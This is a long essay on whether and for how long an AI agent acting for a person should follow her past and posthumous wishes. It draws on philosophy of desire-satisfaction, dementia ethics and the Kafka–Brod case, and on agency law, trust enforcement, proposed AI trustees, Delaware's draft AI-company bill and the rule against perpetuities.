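Concurrentism is hard to accept when someone has worked for something all their life. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) imagined spending fifty years trying to save Venice, only for a flood to destroy the city after his death. He thought it defensible either to claim or to deny that his life had gone less well than people believed, but he found it hard to see why anyone would deny it without assuming that only experience matters. Concurrentists do have another reason, which is that he no longer wants Venice to survive, but that is an odd reason to discount a desire he held until he died.

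Bruckner argues in *Present desire satisfaction and past well-being* that satisfying past desires can be good for people who no longer have them. On the view Bruckner rejects, someone who wants fame today and becomes famous tomorrow gains nothing if the wish disappears overnight.

### Desires that depend on their own persistence

Parfit noticed that some desires carry an unstated condition that we still have them when the time comes. He might want to swim when the moon rises, but probably only if he still feels like swimming then. If he doesn't, staying on the beach frustrates no desire. The boy's wish for a roller-coaster ride is probably conditional in the same way.

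Wishes about what happens after death are different because, as Parfit pointed out, someone who expects death to be the end has them knowing that they cannot last until they are fulfilled. Zed's wish to be cremated did not depend on his still having it at the time. So someone who gives this response can dismiss the boy's wish and keep Zed's.

It also makes it useful for Ruth's agent to ask her, while she is alive, whether she wants the payments to continue even if she stops caring about the town. A wish may have other hidden conditions. She may want the school fees paid only if her niece is happy at the school, and the agent could ask about that as well.

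Heathwood imagines asking the boy at six whether he wants the ride even if he no longer wants it at fifty, and getting a resounding "Yes!" This is a difficulty for the response, which then implies that missing the ride is at least slightly bad for him, and that still seems wrong. Adults have such desires too. Between the ages of 7 and 24, Parfit most wanted to be a poet, and wanted this even if he later came to prefer another career.

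*Posthumous Harm and Changing Desires* (Asker 2024) discusses David Boonin's attempt to make this implication easier to accept. In the example, Chris has wanted for years to listen to rock music on his fiftieth birthday, whatever his tastes are by then. A week beforehand his tastes begin to change, and on the day his friends play the easy listening music he now prefers. Boonin holds that the friends harm Chris with respect to his life as a whole, because they frustrate his old desire, but make the rest of his life go better. He thinks the harm no longer seems absurd once we notice this difference.

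Asker replies with the case of Andy, who wants exactly one poem read at his eightieth birthday party. He first chooses Maya Angelou's "Still I Rise" but after careful thought replaces it with her "On Aging". When he chooses each poem, he wants it read whether or not he still wants it on the day. A few days before the party, a stroke leaves him unable to have desires about poetry. By his birthday both desires are in the past, so satisfying or frustrating either one affects only his life as a whole. If the desires were equally strong, the benefit of reading one poem would cancel the harm of not reading the other, and his family would have no reason to prefer "On Aging", though that is surely the poem they should read. Asker also gives a version in which a man called Alex chooses a poem for his funeral.

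An AI agent would often face this problem. It might have records of everything Ruth has asked for over thirty years, including plans she dropped long ago, and it would need a reason to disregard those plans.

### Changing one's mind

A more promising response is to disregard a desire if its holder changed their mind. Asker defends a version called the Modified Desire Principle, on which an event harms a person if:

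1. the person wants something to be true;
2. the event makes it false; and
3. the person will not abandon the desire before the time it concerns.

Losing a desire through death or a stroke does not count as abandoning it. Andy gave up his desire for "Still I Rise" but not for "On Aging", so only the loss of "On Aging" would harm him under this principle. Zed's wish also survives, because he died without changing his mind. Ruth's agent should follow the latest version of each instruction.

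Asker supports this by comparing desires with promises and wills. If an artist tells a gallery owner that she no longer cares whether he shows her work, he doesn't have to keep his promise to show it. If parents disinherit a child in a new will, the old one no longer counts as their will.

The distinction also helps answer an argument that the dead have nothing at stake. The argument starts from a claim many attribute to Parfit, that we have no reason to fulfil desires we no longer care about. The dead no longer care about anything, so it seems not to matter how later events affect their desires. Luper (2005), in *Past Desires and the Dead*, finds the argument subtly equivocal. The problem may lie in "no longer care", which could describe a man who lost interest in Venice or a man who died still trying to save it. The claim is plausible only about the man who lost interest.

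Heathwood doubts that the response is adequate. Suppose Brandt's son lost his desire for the ride because he hit his head, without ever changing his mind. It still seems that we can ignore the desire when he is fifty. But Andy also lost interest in poetry through an injury, and his last choice seems to matter. Perhaps this is because the son, assuming he recovered, has had more than forty years to decide what he wants, whereas Andy has had no chance to reconsider. If so, an old wish should stop counting once its holder has been able to reconsider, whether or not they remember it, and the last wishes of the dead should still count because the dead never get that chance.

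Douglas Portmore raises two further objections, which Asker discusses. If Alex keeps switching between the two poems, only the one he happened to want when he died counts. The principle also seems to ignore how long or how strongly someone held a desire. A man might care about something for decades and then drop it because of a sudden infatuation.

Asker answers that the principle is meant to identify only some cases of harm, and that one can restrict it to stable, long-standing desires. This is enough to show that posthumous harm is possible, but an agent still has to choose a poem. In Alex's case the choice hardly matters, since either poem would do. The infatuation case is harder. If Ruth cancelled the footpath a week before her death to please a new friend, the agent would have to decide whether she had really changed her mind.

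An agent should be slow to override its principal's current wishes in favor of her earlier ones. Parfit describes a young Russian socialist who expects to inherit land and wants to give it to the poor. Fearing that his ideals will fade, he makes his wife promise not to let him keep the land. When he inherits it, he asks her to let him keep it. Many people think she has a reason to refuse. Asker suggests they think so because the poor would benefit. If he had instead made her promise to stop him from giving the land away, and had later become generous, few would want her to keep that promise. An agent that enforces earlier wishes only when it admires them is following its own values rather than its principal's.

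### Harms that no longer matter

The remaining response is that frustrating a past desire does harm someone, but people may ignore past harms. On this view, missing the ride is bad for Brandt's son, but the harm occurs when he was six, so at fifty he can disregard it. The harm of burying Zed likewise occurs during his lifetime, so nobody deciding what to do with his body needs to take it into account.

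On this view, posthumous harm is possible but gives no one a reason to prevent it. Ruth's agent could know that keeping a copy of her diaries would harm her and still have no reason to delete it. The view also relies on extending the attitude of Parfit's surgery patient from past pain to frustrated wishes, and Heathwood doubts that this extension is rational.

Dorsey (2018), in *Prudence and past selves*, argues that favouring the present and future is defensible for some goods but not for long-term projects. Kauppinen, in *Prudence, Sunk Costs, and the Temporally Extended Self*, explains the reasoning with the example of knitting a sweater. Someone who starts a sweater counts on her later self to recognise the work already done and help finish it, so she would be inconsistent if she gave no weight to her earlier selves' projects.

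Kauppinen objects that this treats one person as a series of different people who can owe each other favours. If they were different people, it would be unclear why ignoring an earlier one is imprudent. If they are the same person, she has reason to care about her past efforts simply because they are hers.

Kauppinen argues that later success can make past efforts more worthwhile, but that satisfying a past preference has no value in itself. On this view, there is no value in merely satisfying the past wish of Brandt's son to ride the roller coaster, because he did nothing towards it except want it. But if a man gives up trying to publish his poems and someone else later finds him a publisher, the success is good for him because he had worked for it. The aim must also be worthwhile. Suppose someone raised in a cult spends his teenage years filling a lake with rubbish, then leaves and starts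 developing recyclable solar cells. Finishing the job at the lake would do little to make his earlier efforts more worthwhile.

Dorsey and Kauppinen both write about how people should treat their own pasts. Dorsey's reasoning is harder to extend to an executor, because Ruth has no later self once she dies, and the agent that finishes her work is not Ruth. Kauppinen's reasoning is easier to extend, because someone other than the poet can find the publisher. It would give the agent a reason to complete something Ruth had worked on, but little reason to carry out a passing wish.

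The change-of-mind response still looks best for most of Ruth's instructions, because it explains why the agent should follow her last decision even if she hadn't spent years on it.

### When the principal is alive but has lost capacity

Dementia makes the problem harder because the person may have new wishes that conflict with the old ones. Dworkin (1986) observed in *Autonomy and the Demented Self* that we can consider someone with dementia as they are now, or in light of their whole life, of which dementia is the last stage. What is best for the person now may not make their whole life better.

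Dworkin later developed this idea in *Life's Dominion* (1993) with the case of Margo, a real woman with Alzheimer's disease whom a medical student described as one of the happiest people he had ever known. Dworkin asked readers to suppose that, while competent, she had signed a document refusing life-saving treatment if she developed dementia, and to consider whether doctors should treat her if she then caught pneumonia.

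Dworkin thought they should respect the document. He distinguished experiential interests, such as enjoying music, from critical interests, which concern what a person believes makes a life good. Margo might have thought that years of dependence would spoil the life she had tried to lead. Dworkin called her right to decide in advance "precedent autonomy". Newton quotes him as saying that a competent person's decisions about future dementia deserve respect "even if they contradict the desires he has at a later point".

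The argument depends on the woman who signed the document being the same person as the woman who now enjoys her days. If she were not, the document would let one person refuse treatment for another. Dworkin believed that personal identity survives even the most serious dementia, and admitted that he would have to abandon many of his conclusions if it did not.

In *Dworkin on Dementia*, Dresser (1995) argues that doctors should sometimes disregard instructions that would hasten patients' deaths when those patients can still enjoy and take part in their lives. This seems right about Margo even if Dworkin is right about identity. When she signed the document, she may have expected dementia to be miserable, and she cannot now compare that expectation with how she feels. Following the document would also take away everything she still has.

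Other critics question Dworkin's view of what people with dementia lose. Jaworska, in *Respecting the Margins of Agency*, disputes the claim that they can no longer form critical interests. *Advance decisions in dementia* argues that they keep some right to make choices now, because choosing gives them a sense of liberty. If either is correct, a patient's present refusal or request can matter for more than the pleasure or distress it expresses.

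Asker's principle implies that Margo's old desire still counts, because she never abandoned it, so treating her pneumonia would harm her in one respect. But that harm may be smaller than the benefit of several happy years. Someone can therefore accept that old wishes survive dementia and still agree with Dresser that the pneumonia should be treated.

Ruth's diaries are a gentler case. Suppose she develops dementia and asks someone to read them aloud. In *What We Owe Past Selves*, Munch argues that if we should respect the privacy of the dead, we should sometimes respect the privacy of our past selves too. That gives the agent some reason to hesitate. But Ruth's instruction to delete the diaries applies only after her death, and she was presumably trying to keep them from other people. The agent could arrange for her to hear them in private and delete them when she dies.

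### An agent that stops changing

In *Acts of Configuration*, Sim, Foong and colleagues (2026) asked 15 people in Singapore how they would want an AI agent to behave in this period. The participants were aged 40 and over, with an average age of 53. Thirteen had close family or friends with a life-limiting illness. Six could not name anyone they would trust to speak for them.

In a two-and-a-half-hour workshop, the participants trained a language-model agent to support advance care planning, in which people record the care they would want if they could no longer decide. They then discussed how they would limit such an agent, using slides that showed it at work before a person loses capacity, after that loss, and after death. Three researchers independently coded the transcripts and compared their interpretations.

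Participants wanted the agent to keep learning while they could correct it, stay fixed once they lost capacity, and stop when it had conveyed their wishes. They generally preferred it to repeat or rephrase what they had told it rather than infer new preferences. One said he was not asking it "to make the right decision" but "to make my decision". Some were open to using the same agent for wills or other planning, but they disagreed about which tasks were close enough to care planning. One wanted any agent that worked after death to be a separate product.

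The study is small, and Sim and colleagues do not claim that its results apply to people in general. It explains why someone might prefer a fixed agent, since one that keeps reinterpreting its principal could drift from her wishes when she can no longer correct it. But the participants were all planning for a condition they were not yet in, so their answers can't show whether the agent should follow a fixed record when the patient seems to want something else, which is the point on which Dworkin and Dresser disagree.

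The proposed agent would advise people who could see the patient for themselves. An agent acting alone would need another way to notice her present condition. It could leave the record of Ruth's values unchanged and still tell her family or doctors that she now seemed happy, frightened or in pain.

### What Kafka asked Max Brod to do

Even when a wish survives the person who held it, someone has to decide what it requires. An agent could follow the words of an instruction, serve its purpose, or try to do what the principal would want now. Franz Kafka's instructions to his friend Max Brod show how much these approaches can differ.

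Kafka died in 1924, leaving notes that asked Brod to burn his unpublished manuscripts, diaries and letters unread. Brod instead published *The Trial* in 1925, followed by *The Castle* and *Amerika*. In his postscript to *The Trial*, he wrote that Kafka had told him about the request in 1921 and that he had refused. Brod argued that Kafka would have chosen another executor if he had been completely serious.

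Brod plainly disobeyed Kafka's written instructions, but Kafka's purpose is harder to identify. If Kafka wanted privacy, Brod could have burned the diaries and letters and published the novels. If Kafka wanted to keep unfinished work from readers, the novels were among the most important things to burn, because he had finished none of them. One of his notes supports the second interpretation. In it, Kafka listed a few published works he thought worth something and added that he did not want even those reprinted.

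Brod's best excuse for publishing is to ask what Kafka would want now. Kafka might have been delighted to learn that readers considered him a great writer, or horrified that strangers were reading his diaries. Nobody knows, and Brod's admiration for the novels gave him a strong motive to guess in favour of publishing them.

The 1921 conversation helps Brod's case in one way, because he never promised to burn anything and Kafka had time to ask somebody else. It is weaker evidence that Kafka did not mean what he wrote. Kafka may still have wanted the papers burned, and either hoped that Brod would relent or had no other friend he trusted with them.

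Asker's account gives a further reason to be careful about guessing. She suggests that only a person's actual desires, and actual changes in them, affect how well that person's life goes. Kafka did not live to read the reviews that might have changed his mind. A prediction that someone would have abandoned a wish therefore does not cancel it as actually abandoning it does. Courts sometimes ask what a dead person would probably have intended, and some people propose training AI systems to imitate the person who set up a trust, but both methods give only a prediction.

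Predictions are more useful when the instruction leaves something open. Suppose the distant town becomes rich after Ruth's agent has been sending money there for twenty years. Taken literally, her instruction is to continue the payments. Sending the money elsewhere would serve her purpose better if she chose the town because it was poor, but the agent should continue if she chose it because people there once sheltered her family. While she is alive and of sound mind, the agent can ask her why she chose the town, since she has forbidden reports about the money but not questions about her reasons.

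## Who may act for the dead, and who can enforce their wishes

After Ruth dies, her agent can no longer ask her what she meant. It may also have no right to act for her, because the law gives that job to an executor or trustee, who must answer to living people.

### An agent's authority ends at death

Suppose Ruth employs a human assistant to send the monthly payments to the town. An assistant's actual authority is the authority to do what the assistant reasonably believes she wants. Under the American Law Institute's rules, Ruth's death ends that authority, but only once the assistant has notice of it. If Ruth dies on Monday and the assistant, unaware of her death, sends the money on Tuesday, the assistant has still acted with authority.

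California has a similar statute, section 2356 of its Civil Code (FindLaw). The principal's death ends the agent's power, but a later transaction with the agent still binds the principal's heirs if the other party acted in good faith and did not actually know about the death.

These rules follow from the definition of agency. An agent acts under the principal's control, and a dead principal cannot exercise that control. The American Law Institute also requires that, when the agent acts, the principal would have the capacity to do the same act in person.

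This makes an agent a poor choice for instructions that begin at death, as four of Ruth's five do. Her assistant cannot start on them until it learns that she has died, and learning that ends its authority.

California makes an exception for a power "coupled with an interest". The American Law Institute's version is a power given as security, which protects someone's property or secures a duty owed by the person who gave the power. Suppose Ruth borrows money from a neighbour and gives him the power to sell one of her fields if she doesn't repay it. The power protects him, so it survives her death for as long as the debt does. Ruth could not use this exception simply to keep an assistant working for her, because wanting an instruction obeyed is not a debt. The exception might cover the school fees if she had a contract with the school and gave it a power over one of her accounts as security,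 but that power would exist to protect the school.

An agent's authority also normally ends when the principal loses capacity, as with dementia, once the agent has notice that the loss is permanent or that a court has ruled on it. But the principal can prevent this in advance with a written document. Ruth could therefore keep a human agent through ten years of dementia, though the agent's authority would still end when she died.

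### An AI agent that is still running

If Ruth dies on Monday, her AI agent will still send Tuesday's payment unless it receives an instruction not to.

Strictly, the rules about agents' authority do not apply to an AI agent, since the American Law Institute defines agency as a relationship between persons. But it would be strange if software could spend Ruth's money when a human assistant who knows she has died may not. The money now belongs to her estate, and no living person with a right to it has asked the agent to do anything.

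It is less clear when software has "notice" of a death. The agent might have an unread email from the hospital, or be able to infer from a week of unanswered messages that something was wrong. A draft bill, the Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), contains one possible test. It would presume that an AI agent knows any fact it possesses or can derive from its structure, abilities and training. The bill concerns companies, not private estates, but under a similar test an agent with access to Ruth's inbox could lose its authority within hours.

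According to the American Law Institute, an agent whose actual authority has ended can keep *apparent* authority for as long as a third party can reasonably believe that nothing has changed. If an AI agent went on sending messages in its usual style for months, the school's bursar would have no reason to suspect that Ruth had died. So the agent should tell the people it deals with about her death and stop doing anything irreversible. Deleting the diaries that afternoon, for example, would take the decision away from whoever is now entitled to make it.

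### The executor and the trustee

The person entitled to make it is usually the executor, whose authority comes from the will and so does not require a living principal. The Utah Legislature (2026) defines "will" to include a document that merely appoints an executor.

An executor could keep Ruth's AI agent running and use it to find her accounts, list her debts and write to her bank. The agent would then work for the executor, who could overrule it or turn it off. So if Ruth wants her diaries deleted after she dies, she needs to convince the executor as well as instruct the agent.

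A trustee's position is stronger because the trustee holds legal title to the property, as Crawford notes in *Less Trust Means More Trusts*. If Ruth put money into a trust for the town while she was alive, her death would not change the trustee's powers, because the trustee was never her agent.

But somebody who legally owns a fund, and whose benefactor is dead, could be tempted to keep it.

### Someone has to be able to complain

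Trust law traditionally lets the beneficiary enforce the trust. If the trustee of the school-fees fund buys a boat with the money, the niece can take the trustee to court without Ruth being there. An adult would act for the niece while she is a child.

Nobody can enforce a private trust that has a purpose but no beneficiaries. In 1804, in *Morice v Bishop of Durham*, an English court established that such trusts are generally void unless the purpose is charitable, partly because a court cannot control a trust that no one has a right to enforce. Lawyers call the requirement that someone have this right the beneficiary principle. It rules out trusts like the one for Ruth's boarded-up house. The people best placed to go to court about the house are those who inherit the rest of her estate, and they would probably ask to sell it.

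There are several exceptions, and in most of them somebody else takes the beneficiary's place:

- **Charities.** In the United States the state attorney general enforces charitable gifts on behalf of the public. The donor usually cannot. As Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship, explains, the common law treats even a gift with conditions attached as a complete transfer, so the donor has no standing to sue afterwards.
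- **Pets.** The Student Lawyer describes an English case from 1842, *Pettingall v Pettingall*, in which a man left £50 a year for the upkeep of his favourite horse. The court upheld the gift because the person who would inherit whatever was left over could enforce it.
- **Graves.** Courts have also accepted some trusts to look after a grave, but they have not extended this to every memorial. In *Re Endacott* (1959), a man left money to a parish council for "some useful memorial to myself", and the gift failed because it was too vague.
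- **Purpose trusts under statute.** Many legislatures now allow private trusts for a purpose, often with an appointed enforcer who stands in for the missing beneficiary. JD Supra's *What Is a Purpose Trust?* gives the upkeep of a work of art or a historic building as an example. Scotland legislated on private purpose trusts in 2024, while English law still generally refuses them.

The stand-ins are not equally good. In the case of the horse, the heir had a reason to complain if the executor pocketed the £50, because complaining might get him the money, but he had much less reason to care whether the horse was well fed. Dusty Springfield's will directed that her cat hear her recordings every night at bedtime, and it is hard to imagine anyone suing if that didn't happen.

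A lawyer can sometimes avoid the problem by giving a person something to lose. In *Trusts for pets*, Rounds describes a trust that pays someone an income for as long as they look after the animal properly. The carer is an ordinary beneficiary and can forfeit the income by neglecting the pet. Ruth could similarly leave the landowner an income on condition that the footpath stays open. The owner would then have a reason to keep it clear, though someone would still have to check that it was.

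The attorney general would be responsible for enforcing a charitable gift to the distant town, but is unlikely to notice if the payments stop. Ruth's wish never to receive a report makes this worse, because while she is alive, she is probably the only person outside the arrangement who knows that the money is supposed to arrive.

### Crawford's argument about beneficiaries

*Trust Law's Beneficiary Problem* (Crawford, 2026) argues that the beneficiary principle was a way of making sure that somebody with a legal claim could monitor the trustee. According to the paper, the principle was never a unified theory of human flourishing, although it is easy to read as a moral claim that property should serve people and not abstract purposes.

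American law now makes many exceptions to the old rule, allowing trusts for animals, cryopreserved remains and various other private purposes. Crawford sees the spread of these exceptions as a response to real limitations in the rule, and thinks the law would most likely also allow a trust to maintain an AI companion forever. That would be an extreme case, because a chatbot is not a living thing that can suffer from neglect, and its owner would no longer be there to talk to it.

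If Crawford is right, an enforcer could in principle do a beneficiary's job. But she worries about how far the law has moved from protecting beneficiaries towards giving settlors whatever they want. She argues that this shift pushes aside people who would otherwise have rights, gives trustees too much discretion, and raises questions about who gets the use of wealth. She would reclassify and rename purpose trusts because they lack the feature that made trusts accountable. She would also impose stricter duties on trustees, more oversight, time limits, and caps on how much property anyone could tie up this way.

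The caps and time limits seem the most useful of these for an AI agent. Stricter duties achieve little if nobody is watching the trustee, and oversight depends on an overseer who stays interested. A cap gives someone a motive to watch. If the law capped what Ruth could set aside for the empty house, her heirs would be entitled to everything above the cap and would have good reason to check the accounts.

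Naming a beneficiary does not always solve the problem either. *Fiduciary Governance Without Beneficiaries* (Crawford, 2026) discusses silent trusts, which limit what beneficiaries know about the trust. If nobody tells Ruth's niece about the fund, she has a right to the money but no way to discover that it is gone. An AI agent could easily keep perfect records of every payment, but they would protect the niece only if someone on her side read them.

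### Whether an AI can be a trustee

Enforcement also requires someone to bring the complaint against. A court can order a trustee who carelessly loses money to replace it, because the trustee is a person or company with its own property.

Reyes (2024), in *Trust Law and AI*, nevertheless argues that AI should be able to act as an acceptable trustee of an express trust, the kind someone sets up deliberately. He makes no exception for discretionary trusts, in which the trustee decides who gets what. He sees more difficulty with constructive trusts, which courts impose on people who have, for example, acquired property wrongfully, but thinks law reform could deal with it.

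Brown (2025), in *AI and trusteeship*, argues that an AI system cannot be a trustee under English law. He reports that Reyes expects AI trustees to be cheaper and more consistent than human ones, and would appoint human "protectors" to help them and use contract law to deal with programming errors. Brown replies that an AI system has no legal personality, so it cannot owe a trustee's duties or answer for breaking them. He adds that human trustees cannot hand their decisions to software. The Trustee Act 2000 lets them delegate some functions, but Brown reads it as assuming that the delegate is a legal person. He thinks an AI system may keep the accounts or calculate each beneficiary's share, while the trustees make every decision that requires discretion.

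Brown also discusses Zhaoyi Li, who argued in *Artificial Fiduciaries* (2024) that AI might one day take on fiduciary duties. Li's argument helps Reyes, but it is less radical than this summary suggests. She was writing about company boards, worried that directors would defer too much to a system whose reasoning they could not follow, and wanted to keep a human in the loop.

Brown also objects that trusteeship needs a kind of judgement that current AI lacks. His example is a 1987 case about a company that owned a luxury hotel in Torquay. One heir was entitled to 46/80 of the estate's shares in the company and asked the trustees to transfer them to him. Dividing the shares in proportion would have been unfair to the other heirs, because 46/80 is 57.5 per cent, enough to control the company, and a controlling stake is worth more than its fraction of the total. The court refused the transfer,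 and the trustees had to sell the shares on the open market so that everyone received a fair amount.

This is the weaker half of his case. An AI system can be told about controlling stakes, and current models can explain why one sells for a higher price. Human trustees make such mistakes too, which is how these disputes reach the courts. The better objection concerns what happens after a mistake. In *Keech v Sandford* (1726), a trustee held the lease of a market for a child. The landlord refused to renew it for the child, so the trustee took the new lease himself, and the court made him hand over his profits. An AI system might follow the rule against profiting from a trust more faithfully than he did. But if it broke the rule, it would have no profits of its own to hand over, and the child would need to find a person or company to sue.

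American law is a little less clear about delegation. *From Prudent Man to Prudent Machine* points out that the Uniform Prudent Investor Act, a model law on how trustees invest, lets them delegate to an "agent" but doesn't define the word. That leaves some room to argue that a trustee could delegate investment decisions to an AI system. But the Act also requires the agent to exercise reasonable care, which suggests that its drafters meant someone who could be held liable for carelessness. Even if an AI system could be an agent, a human or corporate trustee would still have to choose and supervise it.

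### A trustee trained to think like the settlor

Some American estate planners hope trustees could use AI to predict what the dead person would have decided.

*Alternatives to the Virtual Clone Trustee* recounts a 2012 proposal by Avi Kestenbaum and his co-authors for a program that would make decisions exactly as a client would. They planned to gather data from personality tests, including the Rorschach inkblot test, and from observing the client's daily behaviour. In May 2025 Stephen Murphy and David Hirsch, two lawyers at the firm McGuireWoods, published an updated version, the "settlor-trained AI" trustee. In *Could Artificial Intelligence Allow Settlors to Guide and Control Trusts Forever?*, Murphy (2025) explains that the settlor would train a model on emails, texts, social media posts, journals and answers to hypothetical questions. After the settlor's death, the model would decide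 what to do when something unforeseen happened.

Murphy accepts that the model probably cannot be the trustee under current law, because most states allow only individuals and certain entities, such as banks and trust companies, to serve. He and Hirsch suggest a way round this:

1. The settlor appoints a limited liability company as trustee.
2. A human being manages the company.
3. The company's operating agreement requires the manager to follow the AI model's directions.

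The company can own property and a beneficiary can sue it, which deals with the lack of legal personality. It is unclear whether an ordinary company would qualify as a trustee, since the entities Murphy mentions are banks and trust companies.

Murphy describes the manager as a safeguard against the model's errors. But if the operating agreement obliges the manager to follow the model, the manager cannot stop a foolish decision without breaking the agreement. If the manager may refuse, then the manager makes the decision and the model's output is only advice.

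Murphy and Hirsch discuss milder arrangements that avoid this difficulty. The model could share decisions with human trustees, or it could only advise them, as a "living letter of wishes" that they may consult but need not follow. The advisory version fits existing law best, and it would even satisfy Brown as long as the trustees used their own judgement.

Murphy acknowledges several other problems. A settlor who keeps too much control through the model might bring the trust's property into the taxable estate, or lose the trust's intended protection from creditors. The training data could also become evidence in a family dispute. For Ruth, that is a reason not to use the scheme at all, because a model that could predict her wishes would learn most from her diaries, the one thing she wants nobody to read.

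### Delaware's proposal for companies that AI agents run

No legal change in 2026 has made an AI system eligible to be an executor or trustee in its own right, but Delaware is considering a draft bill, dated June 2026, that would create a new type of company managed by an AI agent. An "artificial intelligence company" could own property, make contracts and be sued in its own name. It would have a single "member", a person or another business, required to provide enough capital. Unlike Ruth's AI agent, the AI agent managing the company would be an agent in the legal sense, with the company as its principal.

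The bill is not law, and as of 19 November nobody had introduced it in the state's General Assembly (Quinn 2026, *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*). In October the chairman of the U.S. House Oversight Committee asked Delaware's governor for documents about it (TechSpot 2026, *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies*). By contrast, a Kentucky legislator is planning a law to confirm that AI cannot be a person or shield anyone from criminal liability (James 2026, *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*).

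Supporters of the Delaware bill think giving AI agents a legal form makes them easier to hold responsible. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026), in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*, write that the bill would create "a defined target to which responsibility and damages can attach". They are hardly neutral, since Patibanda-Sanchez is Delaware's Secretary of State and Nay runs Norm Ai, the company leading the project with the state. But they are right that the bill would provide a defendant with money, which Reyes's AI trustee lacks.

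It would do much less for the dead. Under the draft, a human member automatically stops being a member when they die or a court appoints a guardian for them. A company with no member must dissolve, and the last member's legal representative may then wind it up. So if Ruth were the only member, her company, much like an ordinary agent, would have to stop its normal work at about the time she most wanted it to continue.

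The member can also be a business, which does not die. Only a business could take part in the planned trial, because the bill bars individuals from applying. Ruth could perhaps set up one company to be the member of another, but a living person would have to control the member company and could then use it to dissolve the other.

The bill also wouldn't make anyone responsible for defending Ruth's wishes. If the company acted outside its stated purpose, a creditor, the Secretary of State or the Attorney General could ask a court to dissolve it, though the court could choose a different remedy. This resembles how officials enforce charitable gifts. But outsiders would find it hard to know when to alert officials, because the records a company submits to the state's regulators would be exempt from public disclosure.

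The draft does not specify whether one of these companies could be a trustee, though it bars them from banking and from using the word "trust" in their names. Each trial would last at most two years. Unless the legislature extended the law, it would expire three years after enactment, probably before Ruth's niece finished school.

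## How long instructions should bind, and how long the law lets them

Some of Ruth's instructions would need to bind for far longer than a two-year trial in Delaware, though perhaps none should bind for ever. Deleting the diaries takes a few seconds, and the school fees stop when her niece finishes her education. The footpath, the empty house and the payments to the town have no natural end, so someone has to decide when the agent may stop.

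### What would justify a limit

One possible limit is the death of the last person who knew Ruth. Until then, somebody may remember why she cared about the footpath and may mind on her behalf if it closes. The lawyer Arthur Hobhouse argued along these lines in an 1871 address quoted in *Jurisdictional Competition for Trust Funds* (Sitkoff and Schanzenbach, 2005). He trusted settlors to provide sensibly for people they knew, but he did not think that their affection extended to people they could never meet, or that even the wisest settlors could plan for such people. Suppose Ruth dies in 2030, when her niece is 10. If the niece is the youngest person who knew her and lives to 85, Ruth's instructions would bind for 75 years. If Ruth had also grown fond of a neighbour's new baby who lives to 95, they would bind for 95 years.

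Loss of information probably justifies binding the agent for less than a century. An AI agent can keep every message Ruth ever sent, but those messages cover only the questions she thought about. Suppose each year brings a 3 per cent chance of a question about the footpath that her messages do not settle. The chance that no such question has come up after *n* years is 0.97ⁿ, which falls to a half after about 23 years and a tenth after about 76. The 3 per cent is invented, and a vague instruction would raise more questions than a precise one. But the agent would probably be guessing at what Ruth wanted long before a century had passed.

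The fact that circumstances change does not justify any particular time limit on an instruction. Leprosy took centuries to become rare in Europe, whereas a flood could wash away Ruth's path next winter. This argument supports a review whenever something important changes, with a fixed date as a backstop in case nobody notices. It also allows some arrangements to last a very long time. If walkers still love the path in 2400, there is no reason to close it, but by then it would be open because living people want it, and Ruth's order would add very little.

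Fairness between generations supports a shorter limit. If each generation should get a turn to decide, Ruth's orders might bind the people who grow up just after her but not their children, which gives her about 30 years. Jefferson's limit of 19 years applied the same idea more strictly.

These grounds support following Ruth's instructions for somewhere between 20 and 95 years. None of them supports 500 years, the current limit for a new trust in Minnesota.

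### The rule against perpetuities

English judges reached a limit near the top of that range, starting with the *Duke of Norfolk's Case* of 1682. The Earl of Arundel's eldest son, Thomas, was mentally incapacitated. The earl left some property to his second son, Henry, on the condition that it would pass to his fourth son, Charles, if Henry ever inherited Thomas's estates. Henry inherited them but refused to hand over the other property, so Charles sued. The Lord Chancellor, Lord Nottingham, sided with Charles because the condition was certain to be settled within the lifetimes of people already living. But the judges thought that such a condition could not bind property indefinitely.

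The courts took another 150 years to settle the exact period. In 1886 the American legal scholar John Chipman Gray gave the rule its standard form. An interest in property is valid only if it is certain to vest, if it ever does, within 21 years after the death of someone alive when it was created. That person is called a "life in being" or "measuring life". An interest vests when it is clear who has it and no condition remains to be met.

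The rule therefore limits how long ownership can stay uncertain, and only indirectly limits how long a trust can last or how old an instruction can be. Once all the beneficiaries of a trust are known, they can close it when the period runs out, and the settlor cannot prevent this. Sitkoff and Schanzenbach explain the length of the period as a compromise that lets a settlor provide for anyone they could have known, and for the next generation until it reaches the age of majority, which used to be 21.

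### A gift that passes and a gift that fails

The Ministry of Justice's *Perpetuities and Accumulations Act 2009* (2009), official notes on an English statute, illustrates the old rule with two gifts that differ by a few words. To add dates to these examples, suppose again that Ruth dies in 2030, when her niece is 10 and has no children.

In one version of her will, Ruth leaves a field "to the first of my niece's children to reach 21". The niece is the measuring life. The worst case for the gift is that she dies as soon as her only child is born. If that happens in 2060, the period ends 21 years later, in 2081, on the day the child turns 21. Any child born earlier would reach 21 sooner, and the niece can have no children after her death. The gift is valid because it is certain in 2030 that either a child will qualify for the field within the period or no child ever will.

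In the other version, Ruth leaves the field "to the first of my niece's children to become a doctor". Suppose the niece has a daughter in 2060 and dies in 2065. The period ends in 2086, when the daughter is 26. She might qualify in time, at 24, or not until she is 30, in 2090. Because she could qualify too late, the gift is void from the moment Ruth dies, thirty years before the daughter is born, even if the daughter would in fact have qualified at 24.

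The rule against perpetuities judged gifts by everything that might conceivably happen, which led to some absurd results. Courts assumed that a woman of 80 could have another baby, and that a married man could one day leave a widow who had not yet been born. Sitkoff and Schanzenbach's list of such cases includes "slothful executors", where a gift to whichever relatives were alive when the executor finished distributing the estate could fail because the executor might take more than 21 years. Lawyers found the rule so difficult that in 1961 the Supreme Court of California refused to treat one lawyer's breach of it as malpractice.

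Many legislatures have since adopted a "wait and see" principle. The gift to a future doctor then fails only if none of the niece's children has qualified by 2086, instead of being declared void in 2030.

### Why the measuring life must be human

The measuring life can belong to someone who does not benefit from the gift. English lawyers therefore wrote "royal lives clauses", which ran until 21 years after the death of the last survivor among Queen Victoria's descendants who were alive on a certain date. With so many descendants, at least one was likely to live to a great age. American textbooks describe a similar clause that names a dozen healthy babies from long-lived families and so lasts about a century. According to FindLaw's *Rule against perpetuities*, New York still applies the traditional period but does not allow so many measuring lives that it would be unreasonably difficult to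 prove they had all ended.

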